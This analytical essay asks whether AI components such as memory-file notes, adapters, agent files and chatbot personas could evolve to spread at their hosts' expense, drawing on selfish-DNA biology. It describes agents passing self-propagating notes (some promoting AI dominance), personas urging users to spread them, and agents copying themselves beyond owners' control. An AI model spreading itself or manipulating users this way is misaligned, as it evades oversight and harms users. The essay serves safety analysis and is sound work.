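# Whether a separate route of transmission is enough to produce selfish AI components

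## The question and the ideas it rests on

Some parts of an AI system can spread to other AI systems without anyone copying the whole system. A simple example is a note in an AI agent's memory file. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file editor and a way to send messages, to work through a task over many steps. The model retains nothing between sessions, so the agent writes notes to a memory file and reads them when it next starts. Suppose an agent reads a note with instructions to send that note to every agent it meets and ask them to save it. Each agent that complies adds a copy to its own file. The note may soon be in twenty files, although nobody has copied the first agent or selected it for anything.

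In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) got texts of this kind to pass from agent to agent through the agents' files. The researchers chose the messages, some of which promoted whale conservation and others the dominance of AI over people. A harder question is whether a line of such texts could become harmful without anyone writing the harm into it, because the more harmful versions happened to leave more copies.

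The worry comes from biology. A selfish genetic element is a stretch of DNA that increases its own transmission relative to the rest of the genome, even if the organism gains nothing from it or suffers. Transposable elements, sequences that can move to new positions in the genome, are a standard example. The geneticist Barbara McClintock discovered them in maize in the 1940s. Many leave the old copy in place when they move, so their number grows. Most insertions do little damage, but one that lands inside a working gene can disable it, and researchers have linked such insertions to haemophilia and cancer. Even so, transposable elements make up 30% to 80% of the genome in many animals and plants.

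"Selfish" implies no motive, whether the word is applied to DNA or to AI. A component is any part of an AI system that people or programs can copy as a unit, and its host system is the AI system or group of agents in which it sits and on which it acts. A selfish component is one that selection has favoured for spreading even though it harms its host system. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich caution in *The Selfish Machine* that the word explains most where no intelligent agent does the selecting. Breeders' taste, for example, explains the floppy ears of cocker spaniels well enough that there is little need to say the dogs' genes use the ears to manipulate breeders.

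### What selection needs

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ (variation). The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential success, which Lewontin called "differential fitness"). Offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce (heredity). Lewontin named no mechanism of inheritance and held that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still becomes a larger share of the total.

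Lewontin's simplest example is a set of test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues, who mixed RNA with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying errors produced variants. When the mixture also contained a substance that interferes with copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant variant took 2.0 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. The experiments show that molecules can evolve outside cells, and that which variant has the advantage depends on their surroundings.

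The philosopher Godfrey-Smith, in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, gives the simplest mathematical version. Let variant A make up a share p of a population and variant B the rest, and let each individual leave on average W_A or W_B copies before it disappears. After one round the share of A is

p′ = p·W_A / (p·W_A + (1 − p)·W_B)

Suppose the memory line has two wordings, A and B, and each copy of A reaches three new agents per round while each copy of B reaches two. If A starts with 10% of the copies, it has about 14% after one round and about 86% after ten. Because the equation has no term for the host, A takes over whether it helps the agents, hurts them or makes no difference, unless the harm reduces the number of copies.

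That model assumes exact copying, and a good deal hangs on the assumption. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, works through a case from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which all three of Lewontin's conditions hold and nothing changes. Richer individuals have more children, and wealth is strongly heritable, but children also tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents. The two effects cancel. An equation by George Price separates them:

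ΔZ̄ = Cov(w, Z) + E_w(ΔZ)

Here Z is any measurable trait, ΔZ̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next, and w is the number of offspring an individual leaves, divided by the population's average. The first term on the right measures selection, and is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second measures the effect of inheritance, which is the average difference in Z between offspring and parent, weighted by the parent's w. For the memory line, let Z be the strength of its instruction to be copied. Versions with a stronger instruction may well get more copies. But if every agent weakens the instruction a little when rewording the line, the second term is negative, and the instruction may never get stronger.

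Godfrey-Smith also corrects a detail in Lewontin's wording that matters for AI. The trait that brings success has to be heritable, but success doesn't. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many offspring they have. Similarly, a phrase could spread because one model is easily persuaded by it, and remain common after a less persuadable model replaces that one.

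Selection has to act many times to build anything elaborate. It makes a useful intermediate form common, which gives the next chance improvement more places to occur. Godfrey-Smith's example is the eye, which no single mutation could have produced. But people and language models can write an elaborate harmful instruction in one go, so finding one in an agent's files is weak evidence that selection put it there.

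### Conditions that hold by degrees

Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book on Darwinian populations turned the yes-or-no test into a graded one. In a review of the book, *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the philosopher O'Connor (2012) lists the dimensions: the fidelity of copying, the amount of variation, the strength of competition, how smoothly success changes with small changes in form, and how far differences in success depend on individuals' own features, such as limb length, rather than on accidents, such as being struck by lightning. A population that scores high on all of these is a paradigm case, in which selection can produce useful new structures. Others are minimal or marginal cases, in which something like selection occurs but may build very little.

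*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews with Godfrey-Smith's replies, describes the effects of a low score. If copying is too inaccurate, improvements are lost faster than they accumulate. If success has little to do with an individual's own features, the population changes at random, which biologists call drift. And if small changes in form cause large changes in success, a population gets stuck with a poor arrangement because no series of small steps leads to a better one.

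Copying can also be too accurate to allow evolution. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases because they multiply without any source of variation. Such a virus can spread throughout a network without evolving.

An individual's success can also stop depending on its own features because a larger unit has taken control. The cells of the human body descend from free-living cells that competed with each other. Inside the body, a cell's chance of contributing to the next generation depends on whether it is in the germ line, which produces eggs and sperm, and hardly at all on its own features. Godfrey-Smith calls this loss of evolutionary capacity "de-Darwinizing", and cancer results when it fails. A developer who decides which prompt goes into every copy of a product may de-Darwinize prompts in much the same way.

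O'Connor objects that a single number can't capture some of these dimensions, since fidelity, for example, may differ from trait to trait. Memory lines support this objection, because Papadopoulos and colleagues saw some of them keep spreading after their original message had dissolved. Godfrey-Smith falls back on rough grades such as high, intermediate and low. These are often enough to decide whether a kind of AI component could evolve at all.

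### The parts of an AI system

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. Anyone who has the weight file and a large enough computer can run the model. An adapter is a much smaller file of additional weights that must be used with a compatible model and changes how that model behaves, for instance by making it better at legal documents.

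A prompt is the text that a model receives when it runs. The system prompt is the part that holds the model's standing instructions, and a product's users often never see it. A skill file is a reusable set of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for one type of task.

Memory files hold what an agent has written down for later sessions, but they can also act as prompts. In one of the set-ups that Papadopoulos and colleagues used, each agent had an empty file called MEMORY.md and another called SOUL.md, and the software inserted the contents of SOUL.md into the system prompt. Whatever an agent wrote in SOUL.md therefore became an instruction to it the next time it ran.

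A persona is a character that a model takes on, with its own tone, opinions and stock phrases. It can appear in a new system without having its own file, either because a prompt describes it or because a new model has learned it from text that an older model wrote.

A component has its own route of transmission if it can enter new host systems without anyone copying or choosing its present host, as the memory line at the start can.

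### The argument in five premises

Boudry and Friederich were replying to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who claims that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. That claim concerns whole AI systems. The argument for selfish components concerns their parts, and it needs steps that Lewontin's list leaves out, because Lewontin's conditions involve neither a host nor any harm to it. Set out in full, it has five premises:

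1. The component has its own route of transmission.
2. Its copies vary, and later copies inherit the variation.
3. Some variants spread better than others because of what they are.
4. The variants that spread better harm the host system.
5. Developer-side selection does not cancel their advantage.

Developer-side selection means the choices developers make when they train, test, release, correct or withdraw systems and their components. Component-level selection means selection among variants of a component through the component's own route of transmission.

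The sufficiency claim is that the other four premises follow from the first. The argument for it is reasonable. Copying is never perfect for long, so a component that keeps multiplying will vary, and some variants will multiply faster than others. Once a component can leave its host, its success no longer depends on the host's, so nothing obvious keeps the faster variants harmless.

However, each of these steps can fail even when a separate route of transmission exists. A computer virus that never varies has a route but no heritable variation. A prompt may spread because a well-known company published it, in which case another prompt would have spread as well. A skill file may spread more than its rivals because it works better, which benefits the agents that load it.

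The last premise can also fail, as an example from Lewontin shows. In the "red" mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*, abnormal particles inside the cell multiply at the expense of normal ones, but a mould that contains only abnormal particles dies. Selection among the particles favours the mutant and selection among the moulds favours the normal type, which produces a stable mixture of the two. Selection at a higher level can therefore limit a harmful variant without eliminating it. Developers, unlike moulds, can also deliberately look for the harm.

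Logically, then, the sufficiency claim is false. It might still be nearly true in practice, if AI components with their own route almost always meet the other premises too. Only evidence about actual components can show whether they do.

### Spreading, doing harm and being selected for harm

Three claims are easy to confuse when reading such evidence: that a component can spread, that it can do harm, and that selection has shaped it to do harm. Finding copies in new hosts is enough to show spread. Showing harm requires comparing hosts that carry the component with hosts that do not. Showing that selection shaped the component to do harm requires evidence that several variants were in circulation, that the more harmful ones left more copies, and that they did so because of the same features that caused the harm.

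*Mind Viruses* supports the first two claims but not the third. Papadopoulos and colleagues did use an evolutionary procedure, in which a language model rewrote a pool of candidate texts over several generations and the researchers scored the texts by how well they spread among agents. This procedure selected for contagion, but the harmful content was there because the researchers kept it there. They had fixed the ideologies in advance, and in the tests with long chains of agents they also scored each text on whether its ideology survived as it was passed along. Harmful texts spread less well among the agents than benign ones, though some still got through.

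That comparison does not rule out selection for harm, because it is between different ideologies, and the argument is about variants of a single component. A benign message can also harm its host. In one run, agents assigned to a shared software project took up the whale message and began writing code to translate whale calls. If the versions of the message that distracted agents most had also spread to the most new agents, selection would have been making the message more harmful to its hosts, despite its benign intent.

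## What a separate route of transmission does in biology

In the 1970s geneticists knew of far more DNA than they could find uses for. Some lilies and salamanders have up to 20 times as much as humans, and it seemed implausible that a salamander needed 20 times as many kinds of gene. In *Selfish DNA*, Orgel and Crick (1980) suggested that much of the excess did nothing specific for the organism and had spread simply because it multiplied well. W. Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza independently published the same idea in the same issue of *Nature*. They wrote that "cells themselves are environments in which DNA sequences can replicate, mutate, and so evolve" (quoted in The Finch and Pea, *Quote of the day*, 2012).

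Orgel and Crick expected extra DNA to do only slight harm. If the harm is proportional to the DNA's length, 1,000 surplus base pairs (the units of DNA) in a genome of a billion put an organism at a disadvantage of one in a million. Selection among organisms would need several million generations to remove them. Surplus DNA can therefore accumulate until its total harm is large enough to matter, and then organisms with less of it do better.

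Hickey (1982) went further in *Selfish DNA: A Sexually-Transmitted Nuclear Parasite*, with a mathematical model in which the DNA seriously harms its hosts and still spreads through the population. This spread depends on sexual reproduction. Without sex, a harmful element stays in the line of descent where it arose, and other lines outcompete that one. Sex brings the element together with DNA from lines that don't yet have it, so the element can spread to them.

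### How much harm an element can do and still spread

The limit on the harm takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose that every organism has two parents and that the population stays the same size. Each organism then has two offspring on average. Now let a few organisms carry a new element. Carriers are rare, so nearly all of them mate with non-carriers. If the element reduces a carrier's offspring by a fraction s, the carrier has 2(1 − s) of them. If a fraction k of those offspring inherit the element, each carrier leaves 2k(1 − s) new carriers. The element becomes more common when

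2k(1 − s) > 1, which is the same as s < 1 − 1/(2k)

An ordinary gene present in one copy reaches half the offspring, so k = 0.5 and the left-hand side is just 1 − s. The gene therefore eventually disappears if it reduces its carriers' reproduction at all. An element with k = 0.9 can spread as long as s is below about 0.44, so it spreads even if its carriers have 40% fewer offspring than other organisms. At k = 1 the limit is 0.5. The part of k above 0.5 is the element's own route of transmission, because those offspring would otherwise have inherited the other parent's version.

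Both k and s need to be counted carefully. Fission yeast, a single-celled fungus, has a family of genes called *wtf* that produce a poison and its antidote. When a cell with one copy of such a gene forms spores, the poison gets into all of them, but only spores that inherit the gene have the antidote. López Hernández, Helston and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse mating phenotypes impact the spread of wtf meiotic drivers*, put the gene's share of the surviving spores at over 90%, so k is close to 1. But about half the spores die, so s is close to 0.5, and 2k(1 − s) comes to about 1. A rare *wtf* gene therefore barely gains, because killing rivals doesn't add copies of the gene, and it kills too few of them to affect the population. The killing matters more once the gene is common. With random mating and perfect killing, a gene with a 1% share hardly moves in one generation, while one with a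 25% share rises to about 31%.

An element that spreads by infection doesn't need sex to spread. Suppose hosts reproduce by copying themselves whole, and a non-carrier leaves one descendant on average. A carrier leaves 1 − s descendants, all of them carriers, and also passes the element to b hosts outside its own line. The number of carriers is multiplied by 1 − s + b each generation, so the element spreads when b > s. If carriers leave 10% fewer descendants but infect 15 new hosts for every 100 carriers, their number grows by 5% a generation. If b is zero, their number falls by 10% a generation relative to non-carriers, and after 20 generations they have about 12% of their original share. This case is closer to a note that AI agents pass around, since the agents don't mate.

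How often real elements satisfy the condition depends heavily on how much they harm the organisms that carry them. *Modeling the Evolution of Female Meiotic Drive in Maize* deals with Ab10, a form of a maize chromosome that gets into more than half of a plant's egg cells but can reduce the survival of seeds, pollen and growing plants. When the reductions in survival were drawn at random, Ab10 could invade a population in about 6% of cases. When each reduction was below 10%, it could invade in about 86.5% of cases.

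An element's spread also depends on which hosts it harms. A rare element is nearly always in hosts with a single copy, so s in the inequality is the fitness those hosts lose. The model in *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives* therefore multiplies the full fitness loss by a factor between 0 and 1 for single-copy hosts. In the maize model, Ab10 could always invade if it harmed only plants with two copies, but it completely displaced the normal chromosome in only 1.5% of cases, because the two-copy plants it harmed became common as it spread.

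An element can stay rare even when it has a strong separate route of transmission. Segregation Distorter, a fruit-fly element that destroys sperm carrying a particular target sequence, occurs in most populations of the species worldwide, but its share in each stays below 10%, according to *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*. Harm to the flies that carry it, chromosomes without the target sequence, and suppressor genes elsewhere in the genome all limit its spread.

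### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality applies to a variant that already exists and has a known k and s. It does not cover how the variant arose or whether later versions will be worse for the host.

Suppose variant A has k = 0.7 and s = 0.1, so that each carrier leaves 1.26 new ones. Variant B, with k = 0.9 and s = 0.2, leaves 1.44, and variant C, with k = 0.9 and s = 0.4, leaves 1.08. All three can spread in a population that has none of them, but B grows fastest. B beats A despite being more harmful because it also reaches more offspring, while C loses to B because its extra harm brings no extra transmission. Selection among variants favours a high k(1 − s), so harm increases only if mutation produces more harmful variants whose extra transmission outweighs the extra harm. Some elements with their own route of transmission even help their hosts, as the rings of DNA that carry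 antibiotic resistance between bacteria often do.

In *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, Scott and West (2019) use theoretical models to argue that selection tends to push selfish elements towards a larger effect on the organism. But the larger the effect, the more the rest of the genome gains from suppressing it, so suppressors are more likely to appear and they spread faster. Scott and West conclude that even substantial potential conflict within a genome will often have a negligible effect on the organism. This holds only if suppressors can arise, which again depends on what variation is available.

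### Selection within hosts and between them

The inequality also treats each host as either a carrier or a non-carrier, whereas many hosts contain a mixture. A yeast cell has many copies of the DNA in its mitochondria, the structures that release energy by respiration, and some copies may be defective. An agent's memory file could similarly hold several versions of one note. The Price equation can handle mixtures if each host counts as one individual and Z is its share of defective copies. The change in average Z is then the sum of two terms. The first, Cov(w, Z), is the change from selection between hosts, and is negative if hosts with more defective copies leave fewer offspring. The second, E_w(ΔZ), is the change within hosts, and is positive if defective copies multiply faster than working ones.

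Suppose two hosts have 20% and 60% defective copies, an average of 40%. The healthier one leaves 1.1 times the average number of offspring and the other leaves 0.9 times. The between-host term is the mean of 0.1 × (−0.2) and (−0.1) × 0.2, which is −0.02. If the defective share in both hosts also rises by 5 percentage points before it reaches the offspring, the within-host term is +0.05, and the average rises to 43% even though defective copies harm hosts. With four times the harm, the hosts leave 1.4 and 0.6 times the average number of offspring, the between-host term becomes −0.08, and the average falls to 37%.

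Mitochondria are a good test of this arithmetic because defective ones harm the whole cell. As *Friend turned foe* points out, poor respiration may affect every mitochondrial DNA molecule in a cell, whether or not it has the mutation. A defective molecule that replicates faster therefore keeps its full advantage, while the other molecules share the harm. *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection* measured selection within individual roundworms (*Caenorhabditis elegans*) separately from selection between them. The share of one defective mitochondrial genome rose steadily as the worms developed.

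Population size can determine whether selection within cells outweighs selection between them. In yeast cultures that start with both working and defective mitochondria, the inability to respire evolves only if the population is small. In a small population, chance has more influence on which cells leave descendants, so selection between cells is weaker, but the defective DNA has the same advantage inside each cell. Mitochondrial mutations that only make yeast resistant to an antibiotic show no trend at any population size, which suggests that small populations do not favour mutants in general.

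Dubie, Katju and Bergthorsson (2024), in *Dissecting the sequential evolution of a selfish mitochondrial genome in Caenorhabditis elegans*, traced a selfish mitochondrial genome from its origin in a mutation accumulation experiment, which breeds each line from very few animals so that selection between them has little effect. Mitochondrial DNA with a new deletion of 499 base pairs came to make up 90% of the mitochondrial DNA within cells, while significantly lowering the worms' fitness. This DNA then acquired three more mutations. These mutations are evidence that a selfish element keeps varying, though a mutation can also become common without helping the element that carries it.

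The worm case shows that a harmful component can become common without a separate route of transmission. Worms normally inherit mitochondria from one parent only, so the deletion had no obvious way into other families. It became common because mitochondria carrying it outgrew the others inside each host, while selection between hosts was weak. A separate route matters most when selection between hosts is strong enough to remove a component that stays within one family of hosts.

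### Experiments that varied the route

Researchers can open or close the separate route in yeast by controlling how the cells mate. A yeast cell usually reproduces without sex, by budding off a copy of itself, but under the right conditions two cells fuse and their combined DNA goes into four spores. Goddard, Greig and Burt (2001), in *Outcrossed sex allows a selfish gene to invade yeast populations*, used a gene called VDE, which causes the cell to cut any matching chromosome that lacks it. The cell repairs the cut using the intact chromosome as a template, which copies VDE across. In replicate populations whose cells mated with unrelated cells, VDE's share rose from 21% to 55% in four sexual generations. It did not change in inbred populations, because when two carriers mate, both matching chromosomes already have VDE.

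The outcrossed results fitted a model in which 82% of individuals came from outcrossing and VDE reached 74% of the spores from mixed matings. If p is VDE's share, those figures imply that each generation adds 0.82 × (2 × 0.74 − 1) × p(1 − p), and four rounds of this take 21% to 54%. Goddard and colleagues estimated both percentages from the same populations, so the match doesn't independently confirm the model, but it does show that outcrossing and biased transmission are enough to produce the result. The experiment is limited because VDE is almost harmless. Its effect on ordinary cell division, estimated from the inbred populations, was under 1%, whereas an element with k = 0.74 could spread despite reducing its host's fitness by up to about 32% if all mating were between unrelated cells. The experiment therefore shows that a gene can spread with no benefit to its host, but gives little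 evidence about what happens when the gene does serious damage.

A separate route of transmission can evidently be enough for a selfish gene to spread even if the route is open only part of the time. Most natural populations are neither fully outcrossed nor fully inbred. López Hernández and colleagues measured how far fission yeast departs from random mating, on a scale from 0 (random) to 1 (cells mate only within their own clone). The common laboratory strain scored 0.57, and some wild strains mated more randomly. In mathematical models and in evolving populations, the observed amount of inbreeding slowed the spread of a *wtf* gene but did not stop it, provided the gene did not reduce fitness in other ways. Every strain researchers have checked contains between 4 and 14 of these genes.

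To persist over longer periods, an element may also need a route between species. Once a gene like VDE is in every member of a species, there are no empty chromosomes left, and a copy that can no longer spread does as well as one that can. Goddard and Burt (1999), in *Recurrent invasion and extinction of a selfish gene*, looked for a similar gene in 20 yeast species. Some had working copies, some had broken copies and some had none, in a pattern that did not follow the species' family tree. The gene's tree also differed from that of its hosts. Both findings point to repeated transfer between species.

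Transposable elements, sequences that can move within a genome, have proved harder to test. In *Asexual reproduction reduces transposable element load in experimental yeast populations*, Bast, Jaron and colleagues (2019) examined DNA from four yeast populations that had mated every 90 generations and four that had never mated. Over about 1,000 generations, the estimated number of full-length elements fell from about 50 to 41 in the asexual populations and held steady in the sexual ones. The team concluded that sex is the underlying cause of the elements' success.

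Chen and Zhang (2021), in *Asexual Experimental Evolution of Yeast Does Not Curtail Transposable Elements*, reanalysed the data and traced the decline to a probable measurement fault. Sequencing machines read DNA in short pieces, and the software misses many elements when each stretch is read fewer than about 20 times on average (20-fold coverage). The asexual samples had lower coverage than the sexual ones, and their coverage fell further in later generations. When Chen and Zhang removed the poorly covered samples, the decline disappeared. In 40 other asexual populations with 100-fold coverage, the average count of elements and fragments of elements was 452.48 at the start and 452.51 after 1,000 generations.

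The reanalysis overturns the reported effect but doesn't show that sex makes no difference. Chen and Zhang estimated that an element makes a new copy about 1.26 times per million generations and disappears about 0.9 times per million. At that rate a genome with 50 elements gains about 0.06 of a copy in 1,000 generations, so an experiment of that length would have little to detect. The "sexual" populations also reproduced asexually 89 times out of 90. Sex also reshuffles DNA, which makes it easier for selection to remove harmful copies. Such comparisons are therefore hard to interpret, because sex can give transposable elements a route of transmission while strengthening selection against them. Comparisons between species are also inconclusive. *No Accumulation of Transposable Elements in Asexual Arthropods* (Bast, Schaefer and colleagues, 2015) compared five asexual lineages of water fleas,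 wasps and mites with their sexual relatives and found no evidence that the asexual ones had more transposable elements.

*Sex drives intracellular conflict in yeast* (Harrison, MacLean and colleagues, 2014) comes closest to filling the gaps in the inequality, because it examines whether an element becomes more harmful and whether new ones appear. The researchers followed the 2-micron plasmid, a small ring of DNA that yeast cells carry separately from their chromosomes. Even if only one of two mating cells has the plasmid, all four spores usually receive it, so k is close to 1. After 22 rounds of sex, the number of copies per cell had risen by about 13.2 (± 5.6), while in populations without sex it fell by about 5.1.

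Each additional copy lowers the host's fitness by roughly 0.09%, according to Harrison's doctoral thesis, *Evolution of a selfish genetic element* (2010), so the increase would lower a cell's fitness by about 1.2%. The thesis describes the number of copies in asexual populations as constant, not falling, so the rise with sex is the better-supported half of the result. The harm grew where the plasmid had a separate route of transmission, as the argument for selfish components predicts. But it remained tiny compared with the fitness loss of nearly one half that the inequality permits for such an element. Yeast with the plasmid typically grows only 1% to 3% more slowly than yeast without it.

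New parasites also emerged in the same study. Mitochondria that could not support respiration quickly invaded the sexual populations but not the asexual ones. Kashko and colleagues (2025), in *Inheritance bias of deletion-harbouring mtDNA in yeast*, note that when a normal strain mates with one whose mitochondrial DNA has a large deletion, up to 99% or 100% of the offspring can be defective. One likely reason is that the defective strain starts with more copies of its mitochondrial DNA. Mutation produces broken mitochondria with or without sex, but sex gave them a route into healthy lines when they would otherwise have died out with their carriers.

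### What the cell supplies

The yeast results support treating the route as an enabling condition. VDE and defective mitochondria spread only when the route was open, and the plasmid became more of a burden when it was. But every population in these experiments already had reliable heredity and a source of variation, because the cell copies DNA accurately enough for a gene to keep its identity over thousands of generations, and its occasional mistakes produce new variants. Orgel and Crick attribute the existence of selfish DNA to this setting, because DNA is easy to replicate and a cell has to replicate it to live.

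Testing the effect of the route alone would require an element that can enter new hosts but whose copies either do not resemble it or never differ from it. Few living things fit that description. Even in viruses, which bring some of their own copying machinery, copying errors stay within limits, because too many would leave most of the offspring defective. Biology can therefore show what happens when an element with heredity and variation gains a separate route, but it gives little guidance about a component that has the route and may lack heredity or variation. A note that one AI agent rewords for another may be such a component.

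## Which AI components can spread on their own

If an AI component never reaches hosts outside its carrier's lineage, b is zero in the inequality b > s, so the component can't become selfish through a separate route, however much its copies vary. Whether b can rise above zero depends on what makes the copies and who decides to make them.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list prompts, memories, adapters, tools and code among the parts of an AI agent that later versions can inherit. But a part can persist through many versions of a system without ever spreading to another system on its own. Suppose a model habitually recommends a particular software library. If training fixed the habit in the model's weights, the habit reaches a new system only when someone installs that model there. If the model writes the same recommendation in a file that other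 agents read, or on a public web page, the recommendation can reach systems that run other models, even if the people in charge of those systems have never heard of the first model.

### Weight files, adapters and merged models

A developer copies a model's weight file onto its own servers, and anyone can download the file if the developer publishes it. In both cases people choose the model for its overall performance, and every habit in the weights is copied with it. Models have also copied their own weights in tests, according to *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. Copying of this kind would not need a human, but it would give no single habit a separate route, because all the weights would still be copied together.

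Adapters are easier to move. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves a model's original table of weights W₀ unchanged and adds a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

B is a tall, narrow table with r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows, and α sets the strength of the correction. A 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, A and B together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. People pick adapters from public collections for what the adapters do, and they can add one without choosing a system that already uses it. An adapter therefore has its own route of transmission, but a person usually decides whether to make each copy. An adapter also fits only models whose tables have the right dimensions, and it may work badly on weights other than the ones it was trained with.

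To merge models, someone combines the weights of two or more into a new file, for instance by averaging them. This resembles sex in yeast, since a habit from one parent ends up alongside material from another. But sex gives an ordinary gene no advantage. Merging would give a habit an advantage only if the habit survived merging more reliably than the parent's other features. People also choose which models to merge. Rana and Singh support a proposal by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry to treat adapters, fine-tuned models and merges as genetic material. This makes sense as a statement about heredity, but of the three, only the adapter can move without its host.

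### Prompts, skill files and memory

A system prompt normally spreads with its product, because the developer includes it in every copy. A prompt posted online can spread separately, because readers can paste it into any chatbot. Skill files can spread in the same way through shared collections. An agent with permission to install skills may choose which ones to install, in which case no human has to decide to make the copy.

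Agents can also write these components themselves. Rana and Singh mention Continual Harness, a setup in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one long run. The revisions may accumulate, but they stay with that agent until something exports them.

How a line of memory spreads depends on whether its file is private or shared. A line in a private file reaches a new agent only if someone copies the whole agent or the agent sends the line in a message. A line in a shared file reaches every agent that opens the file. Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish two ways in which text then passes between agents. In some systems, the software follows the designer's rule, storing incoming text word for word and showing it to other agents. In others, an agent reads the text and decides whether to write it down again or send it on, so the text must be persuasive enough for the agent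 to repeat it. Both processes can run without anyone choosing the agent that the line came from or approving each copy.

Configuration files such as SOUL.md are especially useful places for such a line. SOUL.md is part of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents on one's own machine. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the file sets out the agent's personality, values and way of communicating. A line in it can therefore affect what the agent tells other agents.

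### Agents that consist of a few text files

*Personality Self-Replicators*, published in March 2026 under the name eggsyntax, argues that an agent of the OpenClaw type could copy itself much more easily than a frontier model could. The files that distinguish one such agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, whereas the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte. Over a home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, the agent's files would take less than a second to send and the model's weights would take about nine days.

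The new copy doesn't need the weights because it can send requests over the internet to a model that a company already runs, and the framework is a free download. So the agent only has to put its text files on another server and start the framework there. In the post's harmless example, the owner asks the agent to do this. The worry is about agents that do it with nobody in control. The definition leaves out models that copy their own weights, and also personas that need people to spread them. In a later note, eggsyntax credits the idea to RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published in 2025.

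The post is an argument about what could happen, and it reports no agent that has spread in this way. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the nearest event, in which thousands of machines ended up with an OpenClaw agent that their owners had not agreed to install. That followed an attack on a coding assistant, so it shows that an agent can enter a new host without the owner's consent, but not that agents can do this by themselves. A copied agent would also depend on others for a server, a model that answers its requests and perhaps money, and eggsyntax treats each of these as a point where someone could stop the agent.

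In this proposal, the route of transmission belongs to the whole set of files. If an agent always copies all of them, a single line in its memory does well only if the whole agent does, like a gene in yeast that never mates. However, eggsyntax expects such agents to split and combine freely. If they did, single lines could move from one agent to another, and a harmful line could outlast the agents it harmed.

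### Spiral personas

The best-known case of a component spreading among the public involves people at every step. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes chatbot personas that claimed to have "awakened" and encouraged their users to help more of them appear. Lopez called them spiral personas because spirals were a constant theme in their writing. Nearly all the cases began with ChatGPT, probably the 4o version. Lopez found almost none from before January 2025, a few in the following months and a sudden rise at the start of April.

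Three kinds of copying appear in Lopez's account:

- A *seed* is a short prompt that makes a chatbot take on a persona of this type. Users and their chatbots wrote seeds together, tested them and posted them online. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced something with the right character.
- A *spore* is a store of information about one specific persona, which allows it to continue or reappear in a new conversation. Most users kept spores for themselves, but some posted them widely.
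- Users also moved personas to other companies' models, often after the chatbot had suggested it.

In each case, a person copies text. A reader who tries a seed doesn't choose the conversation it came from and may know nothing about it. Seeds therefore have their own route of transmission, but it depends on human decisions. One commenter on the post thought that Lopez had neglected this. If users believe that a persona is a sentient being in trouble, they can help it by posting its text, and the spread is hard to explain without asking what they believe. Lopez replied that a persona could still be a parasite even if its host was acting out of kindness. That may be right, but it doesn't address the commenter's point about what drives the copying.

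Lopez collected the cases by reading through hundreds and possibly thousands of Reddit accounts and a few other websites. This was a reasonable way to find out that the pattern existed, but it can't show how common the pattern was, since users who never posted are missing. It also can't establish who was most at risk. Lopez names heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but had no comparison group of similar users without such a persona.

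The method also can't distinguish copying from independent origin, and this limitation matters more for whether there is a separate route of transmission. Two people may have similar personas because one used the other's seed, or because the same model tends to produce that persona when a conversation turns mystical. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases, and notes that some users were upset to find what they took for their own insights in other people's posts. The timing also suggests independent origin. The rise in April followed an update to ChatGPT on 27 March, and interest fell in August, when OpenAI temporarily retired 4o. Changes to a shared model could cause both the rise and the fall without any seed passing between users. In the few transcripts that Lopez found, users had often started with a seed, so some transmission probably occurred, but its share of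 the wave is unknown.

Movement between models is even more doubtful. *Persona Self-Replication Experiment* reports that pasting a persona's prompt into a different model usually fails to reproduce the persona faithfully, and that fine-tuning worked better. In one test, the model with the original persona looked at 50 pairs of answers and had to pick out its own. It was right 58% of the time, close to chance, when the other answers came from a fine-tuned copy that also had the persona's prompt. It was right 98% of the time when the copy lacked the prompt, so the resemblance still depended heavily on the prompt. However, the test has a serious weakness, because the model mistook answers from an ordinary GPT-4o with the same prompt for its own in 39 of the 50 pairs. Either the prompt alone carried most of the persona to GPT-4o, or the model was a poor judge of likeness.

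The seeds remained online after the wave ended. According to the same post, OpenAI ended the wave by training its models against these personas, sending suspicious conversations to a different model and eventually removing 4o from the chat interface. Evidently, a public text can still reach new readers when there are no longer models that respond to it.

### Traits that pass through training data

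Developers often train one model on text written by another, and the new model can learn more than they intended. Cloud and colleagues described one form of this, subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A "teacher" model is prompted to love cats and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. The student has never seen the prompt about cats, but when the researchers ask for its favourite animal, it may name cats much more often than before.

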